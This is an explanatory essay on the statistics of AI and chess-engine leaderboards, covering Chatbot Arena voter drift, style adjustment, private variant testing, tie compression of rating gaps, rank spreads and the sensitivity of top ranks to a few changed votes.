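People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether users had changed instead. They used the 1,260,967 votes in Chatbot Arena's public log that visitors cast on pairs of frozen models between May 2023 and August 2024. They counted 106 models as frozen, 33 because companies publish them as fixed versions and 73 because their weights are open. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because the model behind each name could have changed.

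Their method compares each pair of models only with itself. In its simplest form, the chance that a voter rejects both answers is

P("both are bad") = a + b × (months since May 2023)

Each pair of models has its own baseline share of "both are bad" votes, a, and all pairs share the same monthly change, b. A pair of weak models gets a high a, so the arrival of better models cannot by itself change b. The estimate of b was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, while the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1 percent. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

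Harder questions could have caused the same rise, and so could changes in how companies ran their models or in Arena's website. Chen and colleagues tested each of these:

| Check | Rise per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No controls | 1.71 |
| Allowing for language, code, maths and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| Only easy, single-question English prompts | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
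| Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Separate baseline between the 11 largest changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Separate baseline between all 56 changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

The rise is positive in every row, but its size clearly depends on the method.

Voters seem to have become harsher. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. For each month later that a visitor arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. Voters were no harsher in the battle right after they saw a strong model, so their standards probably shift slowly.

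Pickier voters are the best explanation for the rise, but the prompts may have become harder in ways the log misses, since it contains labels for them but not their text. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. Under a less favourable assumption about how far prompts can explain votes, that falls to 2.7 times. Each "voter" is a scrambled network address, which several people may share. It is also unclear from the data whether voters demanded more or just noticed more mistakes.

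### What pickier voters do to a rating point

Ratings depend mainly on which answer voters prefer, and those preferences hardly changed in 2024. Among votes that chose one answer over the other, the stronger model won about 66.5 percent, with an estimated trend of zero. The 95 percent interval for the total change between January and August is −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. A change of 1.9 points would widen or narrow a typical rating gap by about an eighth, so the data do not rule out a modest change. The 66.5 percent figure is also an average over many pairs of models, so some gaps may have grown while others shrank.

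The evidence from 2023 is less reassuring. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell as much as 9.4 percentage points below its May level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below. A drop from 72 to 67 percent, for example, reduces a model's lead from 164 rating points to 123. But only about 59,000 of the 646,000 votes in this comparison date from 2023, and they cover a small set of early models.

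"Both are bad" votes can also shrink rating gaps even when voters' preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues count such a vote, like a tie, as half a win for each model. On the same pairs, decisive votes became about 14 percentage points less common during 2024. If they fell from 70 to 56 percent of all votes, and the stronger model won 66.5 percent of them throughout, its expected score would drop from 61.6 to 59.2 percent and its rating lead from 82 to 65 points. If the fit used only decisive votes, the lead would be 119 points both times.

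This compression affects old models that are repeatedly matched against each other, but not necessarily each year's top models. Voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4 percent of all battles on the site in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. Better models had replaced weaker ones quickly enough to offset the voters' rising standards. A model drawn from the later month's battles would have an expected score of about 78 percent against one from the earlier month.

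Frozen models can help correct the share of "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues took 18 models with many votes, 17 of which showed a significant rise in this share in pairs that included them. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include it and subtracted them. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method works like an anchor made of many models, but it corrects only how often voters reject both answers and would not detect a change in what they prefer.

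### Different prompts and longer sessions

The mix of prompts has changed too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4 percent in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, but had fallen to 6.2 percent by January 2025. LMArena reported in July 2025 that, since mid-April, hard prompts had grown to 37 percent of recent prompts and coding prompts to 26 percent. A prompt can count as both.

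A change in the mix of prompts can by itself change the rating gap between two models. Suppose one model scores 70 percent against another on coding and 50 percent on everything else. If coding makes up 15 percent of prompts, its overall score is 53 percent and its rating lead is 21 points. If coding grows to 26 percent, the lead becomes 36 points. A ranking for coding alone would avoid this problem, provided the coding questions stayed equally hard.

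The way prompts are sorted into categories has also changed. LMArena's figures showed an apparent sharp fall in prompts that test instruction following, mainly because it had switched to a new AI model for labelling them. In a small test, 57 percent of the prompts that the old model put in this category belonged there, compared with 89 percent for the new one. However, the new model found only 70 percent of the prompts that did belong, while the old one found 89 percent. In October 2025 Arena tightened its definition of coding and applied it to old votes as well, which kept the category consistent over time.

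A website redesign in May 2025 also allowed earlier answers to influence later votes. Visitors could ask a follow-up question after voting, and the site would choose two new models to answer it. Both models received the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation. About 70 percent of votes were the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes.

When LMArena compared ratings based on first votes with ratings based on all votes, every Gemini model did worse with the later votes included, as did OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick did better. The drop for Gemini models was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous winning answer, so they may do worse partly because they have trouble continuing a conversation that a different company's model began. The same comparison gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. Some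 of the change may also come from differences between visitors who continue and those who stop after one vote.

LMArena said these later votes were a main contributor to the changes in its scores. The redesign can therefore look like a gain or loss in ability on a graph of ratings, although it measured a different task, which was joining a conversation partway through.

### Adjusting for style

Voters may choose an answer because it is longer or better laid out, and not because it is more accurate. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt to separate style from substance by adding four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

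log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here θ_A and θ_B are the models' strengths, and the z terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. Each comparison starts from

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

and LMSYS then puts the four on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the length difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates the weights γ together with the strengths, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style would explain.

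Length mattered most. Its weight was 0.249, so one unit of extra length on the common scale was worth about 43 rating points. Each of the other three features was worth between 3 and 5. The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
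| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Several models could share a rank at that time. Arena now gives each model its own rank and reports uncertainty as a range of possible ranks, so a model's rank can change even if its score does not.

An adjusted rating gap, unlike an ordinary one, predicts how often voters would prefer one model if both answers had the same length and formatting. If a model has an adjusted lead of 20 points and its answers are one unit longer than its rival's, the adjusted lead alone predicts a 53 percent score. Adding the 43 points for length, the model should score about 59 percent in actual votes.

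Adjusting ratings for length may also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. If newer models write longer answers partly because they explain more, the adjusted ratings will understate their progress. An experiment that varied length at random could separate the effect of length from that of quality, but LMSYS used ordinary votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to the tone of answers and acknowledged the same limitation.

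The adjustment for style seems to have become LMArena's default by August 2025, because LMArena announced an exception to it for its new search ranking. A graph that joins older, unadjusted scores to newer, adjusted ones therefore has a break in it. However, LMArena found that the style weights had stayed fairly stable over time, so voters' taste for long, well-formatted answers is probably not a large source of drift.

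### Filters and a new source of votes

Besides limiting repeated prompts, Arena removes battles in which a visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. In July 2025, Arena said these were under 4 percent of votes. That September, it began to remove votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns and to exclude requests for pictures from the text ranking. In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently to all votes. It reported only small changes in rank, but warned that scores might change more for models with few votes.

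These filters probably make the ratings more accurate. But Arena also applies some of them to old votes, so the rating it published for a model in 2025 can differ from the one the model would get from the same battles under today's rules.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from direct (one-model) chats, which may also have stretched the scale. Arena converts 10 percent of these chats into battles, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Visitors can skip the vote, but Arena doesn't count skips, so every vote it counts from these battles is for one answer or the other.

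The lack of ties affects the size of a rating point. Suppose again that the stronger model wins 66.5 percent of decisive votes. In the ordinary battles of 2024, when 63.5 percent of votes were decisive, its lead would be about 74 points. If all the undecided voters had skipped instead, its lead would be 119 points. A fit to both kinds of battle gives a lead between these two figures, and the lead grows as direct chats supply more of the votes. This counteracts the compression caused by pickier voters, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

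### Names that outlast the model behind them

A name on the list may also refer to different models at different times. OpenAI used the name chatgpt-4o-latest for whichever version of its chat model was newest. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against building on it because it tended to change without notice. If the company improves the model while the arena is collecting votes, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a rating between the old strength and the new one.

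Arena has dealt with such changes in several ways. In March 2026 it gave an older version of the image generator grok-imagine-image a dated name and let the plain name refer to the latest version, so a plot of scores by name alone would combine two different models. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of claude-fable-5 in four of its rankings, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Excluding earlier votes makes the scores somewhat less precise but avoids mixing votes from before and after the change.

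A fixed model version's answers can change as well. In Chen and colleagues' data, only 8 of the 40 frozen models they checked had a stable answer length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, grew 5.9 percent longer each month, after adjusting for the opponent, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English. Visitors may have asked for longer answers, or the cause could have been a new length limit or new hidden instructions, known as a system prompt. Arena's April 2026 policy allowed companies to choose the system prompt for the public models they entered.

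In the best-known case, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Arena's list in April 2025, but Meta released a different version to the public. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version to the list and promised to change its rules.

### Publishing the best of several variants

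The Llama 4 dispute drew attention to private testing, in which a company enters unreleased models under code names and learns their scores before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. From the answers, the team attributed 27 models to Meta and 10 to Google. A model can name the wrong company, so the counts are approximate. Several team members disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which also has models on Arena.

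Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, for the same reason that lucky promotions inflated Leela Zero's ratings. Suppose each estimated rating has a standard error of σ, and the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ around their average. If both follow the bell curve, the expected best score is

average rating + m × √(σ² + τ²)

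where m depends on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

With 1,000 votes per variant and no ties, σ is about 11 points. The table compares identical variants with variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if they differ | Part of that gain that is real |
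|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 17 | 35 | 27 |
| 27 | 22 | 46 | 35 |
| 50 | 25 | 51 | 39 |

If the variants are identical, the whole gain is luck, and new votes will gradually remove it. If they differ, most of the gain reflects a real preference among Arena's voters for the chosen variant. But under these assumptions, a company that tested two variants one year and 27 the next would raise its expected published rating by 33 points, even if its average variant had not improved.

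Singh and colleagues entered the same small image-reading model, Aya Vision 8B, in Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, which is ordinary chance variation. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097. That difference is about twice its standard error, which suggests, though not conclusively, that the versions differed in performance.

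They also ran a simulation, but reported its results inconsistently. In the summary they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but in the main text they report about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the first result would require a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second would require 27.

Arena replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to real scores. It estimated the gain from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each at about 11 points. For identical variants, the formula gives 14 points if there are no ties and 11 if 36.5 percent of votes are ties or "both are bad", as in the 2024 data. Arena's figure is therefore a fair estimate of the gain from luck, but it leaves out the gain from choosing among variants that really differ.

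Arena regards that second gain as a benefit, arguing that a good test should help companies find their best model. This argument is reasonable if the goal is to please Arena's visitors, but weaker if people use the rating to measure general ability, because a company can choose the variant these voters like best without making its models any more capable.

### Unequal sampling and retired models

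Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared much more often than others'. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. More battles make a model's rating more precise and give its company more of the visitors' questions, but they do not by themselves raise the rating.

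Those questions are useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the training had not made them more knowledgeable. Going from 23.5 to 49.9 percent corresponds to a gain of about 204 rating points against that opponent. Arena pointed out that another AI model, not people, had judged the comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena's questions can help a model do better on similar questions, but it does not measure how many points a company would gain from real voters.

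Some Arena prompts also recur from month to month. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. A company with access to recent prompts therefore has some idea of what visitors will ask next.

The two sides disagreed about how much of the data went to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues put the share at 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models with only open weights, or 38.6 percent together. Arena put the share for all open models at 40.9 percent.

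Retirement matters more for comparisons over time. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model keeps its old results but gets none on new kinds of questions. If Arena retires a model that is weak in English and strong in Russian before Russian prompts become common, the model's rating will understate how well it would do with later visitors.

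To see how serious this could be, they simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90 percent of the time on the first task but only 20 percent on the second. When most battles switched to the second task, retiring one model at the halfway point changed the order of all four. This shows that the problem can occur, but such complete reversals are extreme. In real votes from 2024, the stronger model's share did not change, which suggests that the relative strengths of most continuing pairs were much more stable.

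Arena's weighting of battles can't correct for changes in prompts over time, because a retired model has no results on prompts it was never given. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that the weights keep scores unbiased however the site pairs models, but this holds only if the models' relative strengths stay the same across prompts from different years.

Singh and colleagues also warned that if too many models retire, the list could split into groups with no opponents in common, and the fit could not measure the gaps between those groups. This was unlikely in August 2024, because the 106 frozen models in Chen and colleagues' data had met in 2,231 different pairs, about 40 percent of all possible pairs. Still, there may be few comparisons linking models released years apart.

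### Arena's later rules

Arena denied that private testing had been secret, and LMSYS (2024) had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But in its reply Arena promised to say explicitly that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* included that statement, along with a public list of the models retired from battles.

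In September 2025 Arena began marking scores from private tests as preliminary until the released model had collected enough new votes. This rule covers more cases than Arena's original promise, which applied only when a company tested more than ten models at once. But Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough; originally it promised to require 2,000.

New votes reduce the bias from luck only gradually if the old ones stay in the calculation. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes, another 2,000 votes would still leave it about 7 points too high. Discarding the private votes would remove the bias at once but make the rating less precise.

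Arena tightened its rules after the Llama 4 case. As of October 2026, a company that wants a score before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if the versions differ, or if the company withdraws access within 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or keep the score private.

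Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit each company to a small number, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither, and companies can still test as many unreleased variants as the site has room for and withdraw any of them before release. When a new model tops the list, readers therefore can't tell whether it was the company's only candidate or the best of thirty.

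## Why ratings bunch together at the top

On 18 November 2026, the ten highest-rated models on Arena's text leaderboard were within 29 points of each other. Under the standard Elo formula, the leader should score only 54 percent against the tenth. Ratings this close could mean that the models have become about equally good, or that one is clearly better but most of the contests failed to show it.

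### How undecided contests shrink a gap

Suppose a share s of all contests reveals nothing about strength, because they end in a draw or because the winner is a matter of chance. The stronger player averages half a point from each of these contests and wins a share p of the others, so

observed score = s/2 + (1 − s)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows the effect more clearly:

observed score − ½ = (1 − s)(p − ½)

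If a share s of contests is undecided, the stronger player's lead over 50 percent shrinks by that share. With a true gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win 90.9 percent of decided contests. If half of all contests are undecided, the observed score is 70.5 percent, which corresponds to a gap of only 151 points. At that share, even a player who wins every decided contest scores 75 percent, a lead of 191 points. In general, the largest observable lead is 400 × log₁₀((2 − s)/s).

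| Undecided share | A true 100-point gap appears as | A true 400-point gap appears as | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | no limit |
| 25% | 74 | 248 | 338 |
| 50% | 49 | 151 | 191 |
| 75% | 24 | 72 | 89 |
| 90% | 10 | 28 | 35 |

A compressed gap still predicts scores correctly. If half of future contests are also undecided, a player with a 151-point lead will score the predicted 70.5 percent. Readers are misled only when they treat the gap as a measure of how much better the player is, or compare it with a gap from a game or a year in which fewer contests were undecided.

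Undecided contests shrink all rating gaps, but they crowd the top of a list more than the middle only if the share of undecided contests rises with strength. Suppose two old chatbots have a true gap of 100 points and a quarter of their contests are undecided, while two new ones have the same true gap but three-quarters are undecided. The old pair would be 74 points apart on the list and the new pair 24, so the gap would appear to have shrunk by two-thirds.

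### Draws and perfect play in chess

Strong chess engines often draw, which limits how far one can lead another in rating. In Berg's figures, equally rated engines drew between 46 and 84 percent of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. A stronger opponent that drew just as often and won every other game would lead by 210 points at the lower rate and 56 at the higher one. AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish and won the rest, which gave it a lead of 100 points, the largest possible with that many draws.

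Regan, in *Truth From Zero?* (2017), compares chess with Go and shogi. AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players, and AlphaZero's was about 1,800 above the best human at shogi but less than 700 above the best human at chess. Regan attributes the difference to draws, which are far more common in chess. That is probably the main reason, although the Go rating also depended heavily on games between related programs, which tend to widen rating gaps.

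Draws also limit how high a perfect player's rating could be. Regan estimates this limit at 3500 to 3600. One of his two reasons is a thought experiment about a champion engine of 2017 that varies its moves slightly, so that no opponent can prepare a trap for it. He assumes that it would score at least 10 to 15 percent against any strategy. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) then rated Stockfish at 3226, and scores of 10 and 15 percent correspond to deficits of 382 and 301 points, which puts the limit between 3527 and 3608. Regan describes this score as drawing two or three games in every twenty. That seems to be a slip, because the engine would need four to six draws. Two or three are worth only 5 to 7.5 percent and would allow ratings of about 3660 to 3740.

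His other reason is based on how large players' errors are. He plots players' ratings against their average error per move, finds an almost perfectly straight line, and extends it to an error of zero. He argues that weaker players' games are enough to determine the line. But nobody has games by a perfect player to test the extension, and Regan acknowledges that his method seems to lose precision above a rating of about 3100.

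A reader, Peter Gerdes, objected that perfect play would not earn the highest rating. He argued that a perfect player only has to avoid mistakes, but a player could gain more rating points by steering each opponent towards positions that the opponent tends to misplay. Regan replied that his claim covers any strategy, including that one, and that a program scoring more than 90 percent against the slightly randomised Stockfish would refute it.

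Any such limit also applies to only one rating list. CCRL rated the best engines above 3400 when TCEC rated them near 3226, so the same limit would be at least 170 points higher on CCRL's scale. SSDF's 2023 rating of 3610 for Lc0 therefore doesn't show that Regan was wrong.

Organisers of engine tournaments can reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side, with each engine playing both colours. This produces more wins, but it separates the engines less than you might expect from the drop in draws, because the favoured side often wins both games and the pair ends 1–1. Suppose an engine starts from balanced openings and gets 7 wins, 90 draws and 3 losses in 100 games, a lead of 14 Elo points. From openings that favour White, it wins 85 percent of its games with White and draws the rest, while its opponent wins 70 percent with White and draws the rest. Draws fall to 22.5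 percent of games, but the engine's score rises only from 52 percent to just under 54, which raises its lead to 26 points.

Engine developers also use a different unit, normalised Elo, which divides the lead over 50 percent by the standard deviation σ of a single game's result:

normalised Elo = 347 × (average score − ½) / σ

The constant scales normalised Elo so that small gaps match ordinary Elo gaps when there are no draws. Draws reduce σ as well as the lead, so normalised Elo shrinks less than ordinary Elo. In the example with 90 draws, the lead is 14 points in ordinary Elo and 44 in normalised Elo. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish is 100 points in ordinary Elo and 217 in normalised Elo.

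Normalised Elo is useful for planning tests because it determines how many games a developer needs to show that one engine is better. In ordinary Elo, a 14-point lead takes about 2,500 games to reach two standard errors above zero if there are no draws, but only about 250 if 90 percent of games are draws. However, a normalised gap can't be used to predict a score without also knowing the draw rate.

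### Chatbots with equally good answers

Many questions that people ask chatbots are easy. If two models both give a good pancake recipe, a visitor may vote for a tie or pick one answer more or less at random. Ties are visible in the data, but a random pick looks the same as a real preference.

Arena also publishes its text list with ties removed, so readers can measure their effect. On 18 November 2026, the second-placed model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was 245 points above Meta's Llama 3 70B with ties included and 353 points above it without them. A large gap like this is estimated mostly from smaller gaps between models, which shrink almost in proportion to the share of votes that are ties. A drop from 353 to 245 points would require a share of about 31 percent. Ties made up 24 percent of Argon's votes and 34 percent of Llama's, so the formula describes Arena's data fairly well.

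Removing ties spreads out the leaders much less. The gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, so ties explain only a small part of the crowding at the top.

The share of ties doesn't rise with model strength either. It is about a quarter for each of the ten leaders and 32 percent for Claude 3 Opus, a much older model. Arena now counts votes from one-model chats, which never include ties, and this lowers the share mainly for recent models. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that people find the newest models easier to tell apart.

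Guesses are harder to correct for. If voters guess in a fifth of their decisive votes, a true 100-point gap appears as 79 points, and removing ties doesn't restore the true gap. Comparing several models on one prompt would help show whether that prompt was too easy. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page on a dataset of 128,287 comparisons, notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt.

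We can check indirectly whether many votes are guesses, because guesses stop rating gaps from adding up. If a quarter of votes are guesses, two successive 200-point gaps appear as 143 points each, or 286 together, but a direct comparison across the whole 400 points gives only 248. Bakshi and colleagues found that gaps between models from different companies add up almost perfectly, which is evidence against a large share of guesses but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Smaller gaps also make guesses harder to detect. With the same share of guesses, two 100-point gaps add up to 148 points and a direct comparison gives 143, a difference that would be hard to detect.

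### Whether harder prompts widen the gaps

If easy prompts hide real differences between models, harder ones should reveal them. In November 2025 Arena introduced the Arena Expert ranking, which uses only the 5.5 percent of prompts that show the most specialised knowledge and need the deepest reasoning. Its older category of hard prompts covers about a third of all prompts. Arena says Expert separates models more sharply. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of 139 models rated above 1300, also recommends it for telling the best models apart.

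The Expert ranking uses only 5.5 percent of the votes, so its standard errors are about 4.3 times as large as the full list's. The gap between two models must therefore also be about 4.3 times as large to be equally statistically significant. For hard prompts, the factor is about 1.7.

Results for coding are mixed. Arena's text list includes a category for software questions, and a separate arena, WebDev, has models build websites. Claude Fable 5, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and the small model Granite 4.1 8B have scores in all three rankings. The text scores are Arena's from 22 November 2026, and the WebDev scores are from Arena (2026), dated 19 June.

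| Rating gap | All text prompts | Software prompts | WebDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 over Granite | 199 | 186 | 453 |
| MiMo over Granite | 161 | 157 | 270 |
| Fable 5 over MiMo | 38 | 29 | 183 |

The size of the gaps between models probably depends more on how easily visitors can spot mistakes than on whether the topic is technical. On Arena's list for software questions in ordinary chat, the top 15 models are within 22 points of each other, compared with 34 for all text prompts. The same models are much further apart in WebDev, where visitors can judge the website as well as the text of an answer. A button that does nothing is easier to notice than a subtle mistake in an explanation.

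The leaders were also well separated in WebDev. In Arena's ranking of 12 February 2026 (Arena, 2026), first and tenth place were 125 points apart, more than four times the gap on the November text list.

Compression may explain only part of why the text gaps are narrower. If the WebDev gaps were the true ones, the formula implies that 40 percent of text votes between Fable 5 and Granite would have to be undecided, and 77 percent of those between Fable 5 and MiMo. The second figure may be higher because two good answers are harder to tell apart, or because Fable 5 is further ahead of MiMo at building websites than at conversation. In addition, Fable 5's June score is based on votes that Arena later discarded.

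Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks AI agents on practical programming, has an even clearer leader. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of the next model, although it was eighth on the text list, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. The index draws on more than a million working sessions and doesn't rely on preference votes alone, so its points may not be equivalent to points on the text list. Still, models that visitors to a chat site like about equally can evidently differ a lot in practical ability.

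### Why first place can be a tie

Every rating has a confidence interval, and when ratings are close together, their intervals overlap. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread for each model, the range from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Arena defines a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose lower bounds are above its upper bound. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper bounds are above its lower bound.

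The leader of the text list on 18 November had a rating of 1526, give or take 10, so its interval began at 1516. Only two other models had intervals that extended above 1516. The runner-up, rated 1522, had an interval that reached 1527, and the third-placed model, rated 1511, had one that reached 1517. The leader's rank spread was therefore 1–3. The runner-up's spread was also 1–3 and the third model's was 1–8, so any of the three could have been the best.

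Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even when their rating intervals do not. The fourth model's rank spread of 3–10 overlapped with the leader's at rank 3, although its rating interval ended at 1513 and the leader's began at 1516.

Comparing two models' separate intervals is also more cautious than testing the gap between them. The leader was 15 points ahead of the third model, with margins of error of 10 and 6 points, so their intervals overlapped. But if the errors are independent, the margin for the gap is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so the leader probably was better. The leader and the runner-up were statistically tied, because the 4-point gap between them was smaller than its margin of about 11 points.

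Wider gaps between ratings narrow a model's rank spread more than extra votes do. The sixth model on the text list had a rank spread of 3–11 despite having 84,375 votes. In the February WebDev ranking, the third model had 9,892 votes and a rank spread of 3–3, because it was 57 points behind the second model and 30 ahead of the fourth.

### How few votes can change the leader

Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the votes that would put a different model first. For each vote, they estimated how much removing or reversing it would alter the gap between two models. They changed the most influential votes one by one, then recalculated the ratings to confirm the result. Out of 57,477 Arena votes, removing 5 or reversing 3 was enough to change the leader. Their work built on that of Huang and colleagues, who had shown that removing a few votes could change the top ranks.

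| Data | Size | Removals needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, images | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, judged by people | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

These numbers mostly reflect how close the top two models were. The 64 models in the text data had about 1,800 votes each on average. With that many, reversing one vote between the leader and the runner-up brings them about 0.8 points closer, so three reversals wipe out a lead of about two points. Each rating would have a standard error of about 8 points, so such a lead was never good evidence of a difference. The basketball results show that the problem isn't specific to chatbots, and MT-Bench shows that a clear leader is hard to displace even in a small dataset.

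By the same arithmetic, reversing roughly 20 of the votes between the top two models would have changed the leader on the list of 18 November 2026, which included more than nine million votes in total. The newest model's rating is the easiest to change. The leader had only 4,273 votes, compared with 20,779 for the runner-up, so each reversal would have changed the leader's rating about five times as much as the runner-up's.

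Changing a few votes would noticeably alter the ranking only if someone chose those votes deliberately. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly changed. They also set a stricter test, in which a model had to overtake the one just above it by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply overtaking it, and in some datasets changing 5 percent of the votes was not enough. Readers who treat overlapping intervals as a tie are therefore much better protected against a few odd or dishonest votes, though not against an organised campaign.

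### Percentages of a rating

On 22 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points and the tenth-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.7, had 1501. The zero on a rating scale is arbitrary, so the leader's advantage as a percentage of its rating is arbitrary too. People who write about the AI race sometimes give this percentage, as Stanford University's annual AI Index has done.

| Change to every rating | Leader | Tenth | Gap as a share of the leader's rating | Leader's expected score |
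|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1527 | 1501 | 1.7% | 53.7% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 527 | 501 | 4.9% | 53.7% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 127 | 101 | 20.5% | 53.7% |
| Add 1,000 | 2527 | 2501 | 1.0% | 53.7% |

The leader's advantage as a percentage of its rating can also fall over time even if the gap in points stays the same. A leader rated 1250 that is 100 points ahead of the tenth model has an advantage of 8 percent. A later leader rated 1500 with the same 100-point lead has an advantage of 6.7 percent. On a list with a fixed anchor, the best rating tends to rise every year, so the percentage will keep shrinking unless the gap grows just as fast.

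Giving the gap in points or as an expected score avoids the problem with the zero. But the distance from first to tenth place also depends on how many versions each company enters. All top 15 models on 22 November came from Google, Anthropic or Meta, and several were the same model with different settings. Four days earlier, the leader was 29 points ahead of the tenth model but 51 points ahead of the best model from the tenth company, SpaceXAI. If each of the three leading companies had entered one more version of its best model, the tenth model would have been closer to the leader, although no company would have caught up.

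## Comparing rating gains from different years and decades

A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent whether the two systems come from 1985 or 2025. But a 100-point gain in the 1980s may not be comparable to one in the 2010s. The opponents change over the decades, and the effort behind a gain and its practical effect can change too.

### Published trend lines

The Swedish list provides the longest series. Its leader at the end of 1984, a Novag Super Constellation with a 4 MHz processor, had 1631 points. Stockfish 12, the leader at the end of 2020, had 3573. The gain of 1942 points averages 54 a year, but the yearly gains were uneven.

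| Period | Leader's rating | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007 | 1631 to 2935 | 57 |
| 2007–2008 | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | under 1 |
| 2013–2020 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 |

The series seems to include the correction SSDF made in 2000 throughout. Chess Tiger had 2696 points on the December 1999 list, but its rating in the series is 2594.

AI Impacts measured the 2008 jump against a straight-line trend. The leader gained 303 points, compared with about 57 expected from the trend, and the surplus of 246 points is the four years of extra progress mentioned earlier. Ten years of extra progress would have required a gain of about 630 points in a single year.

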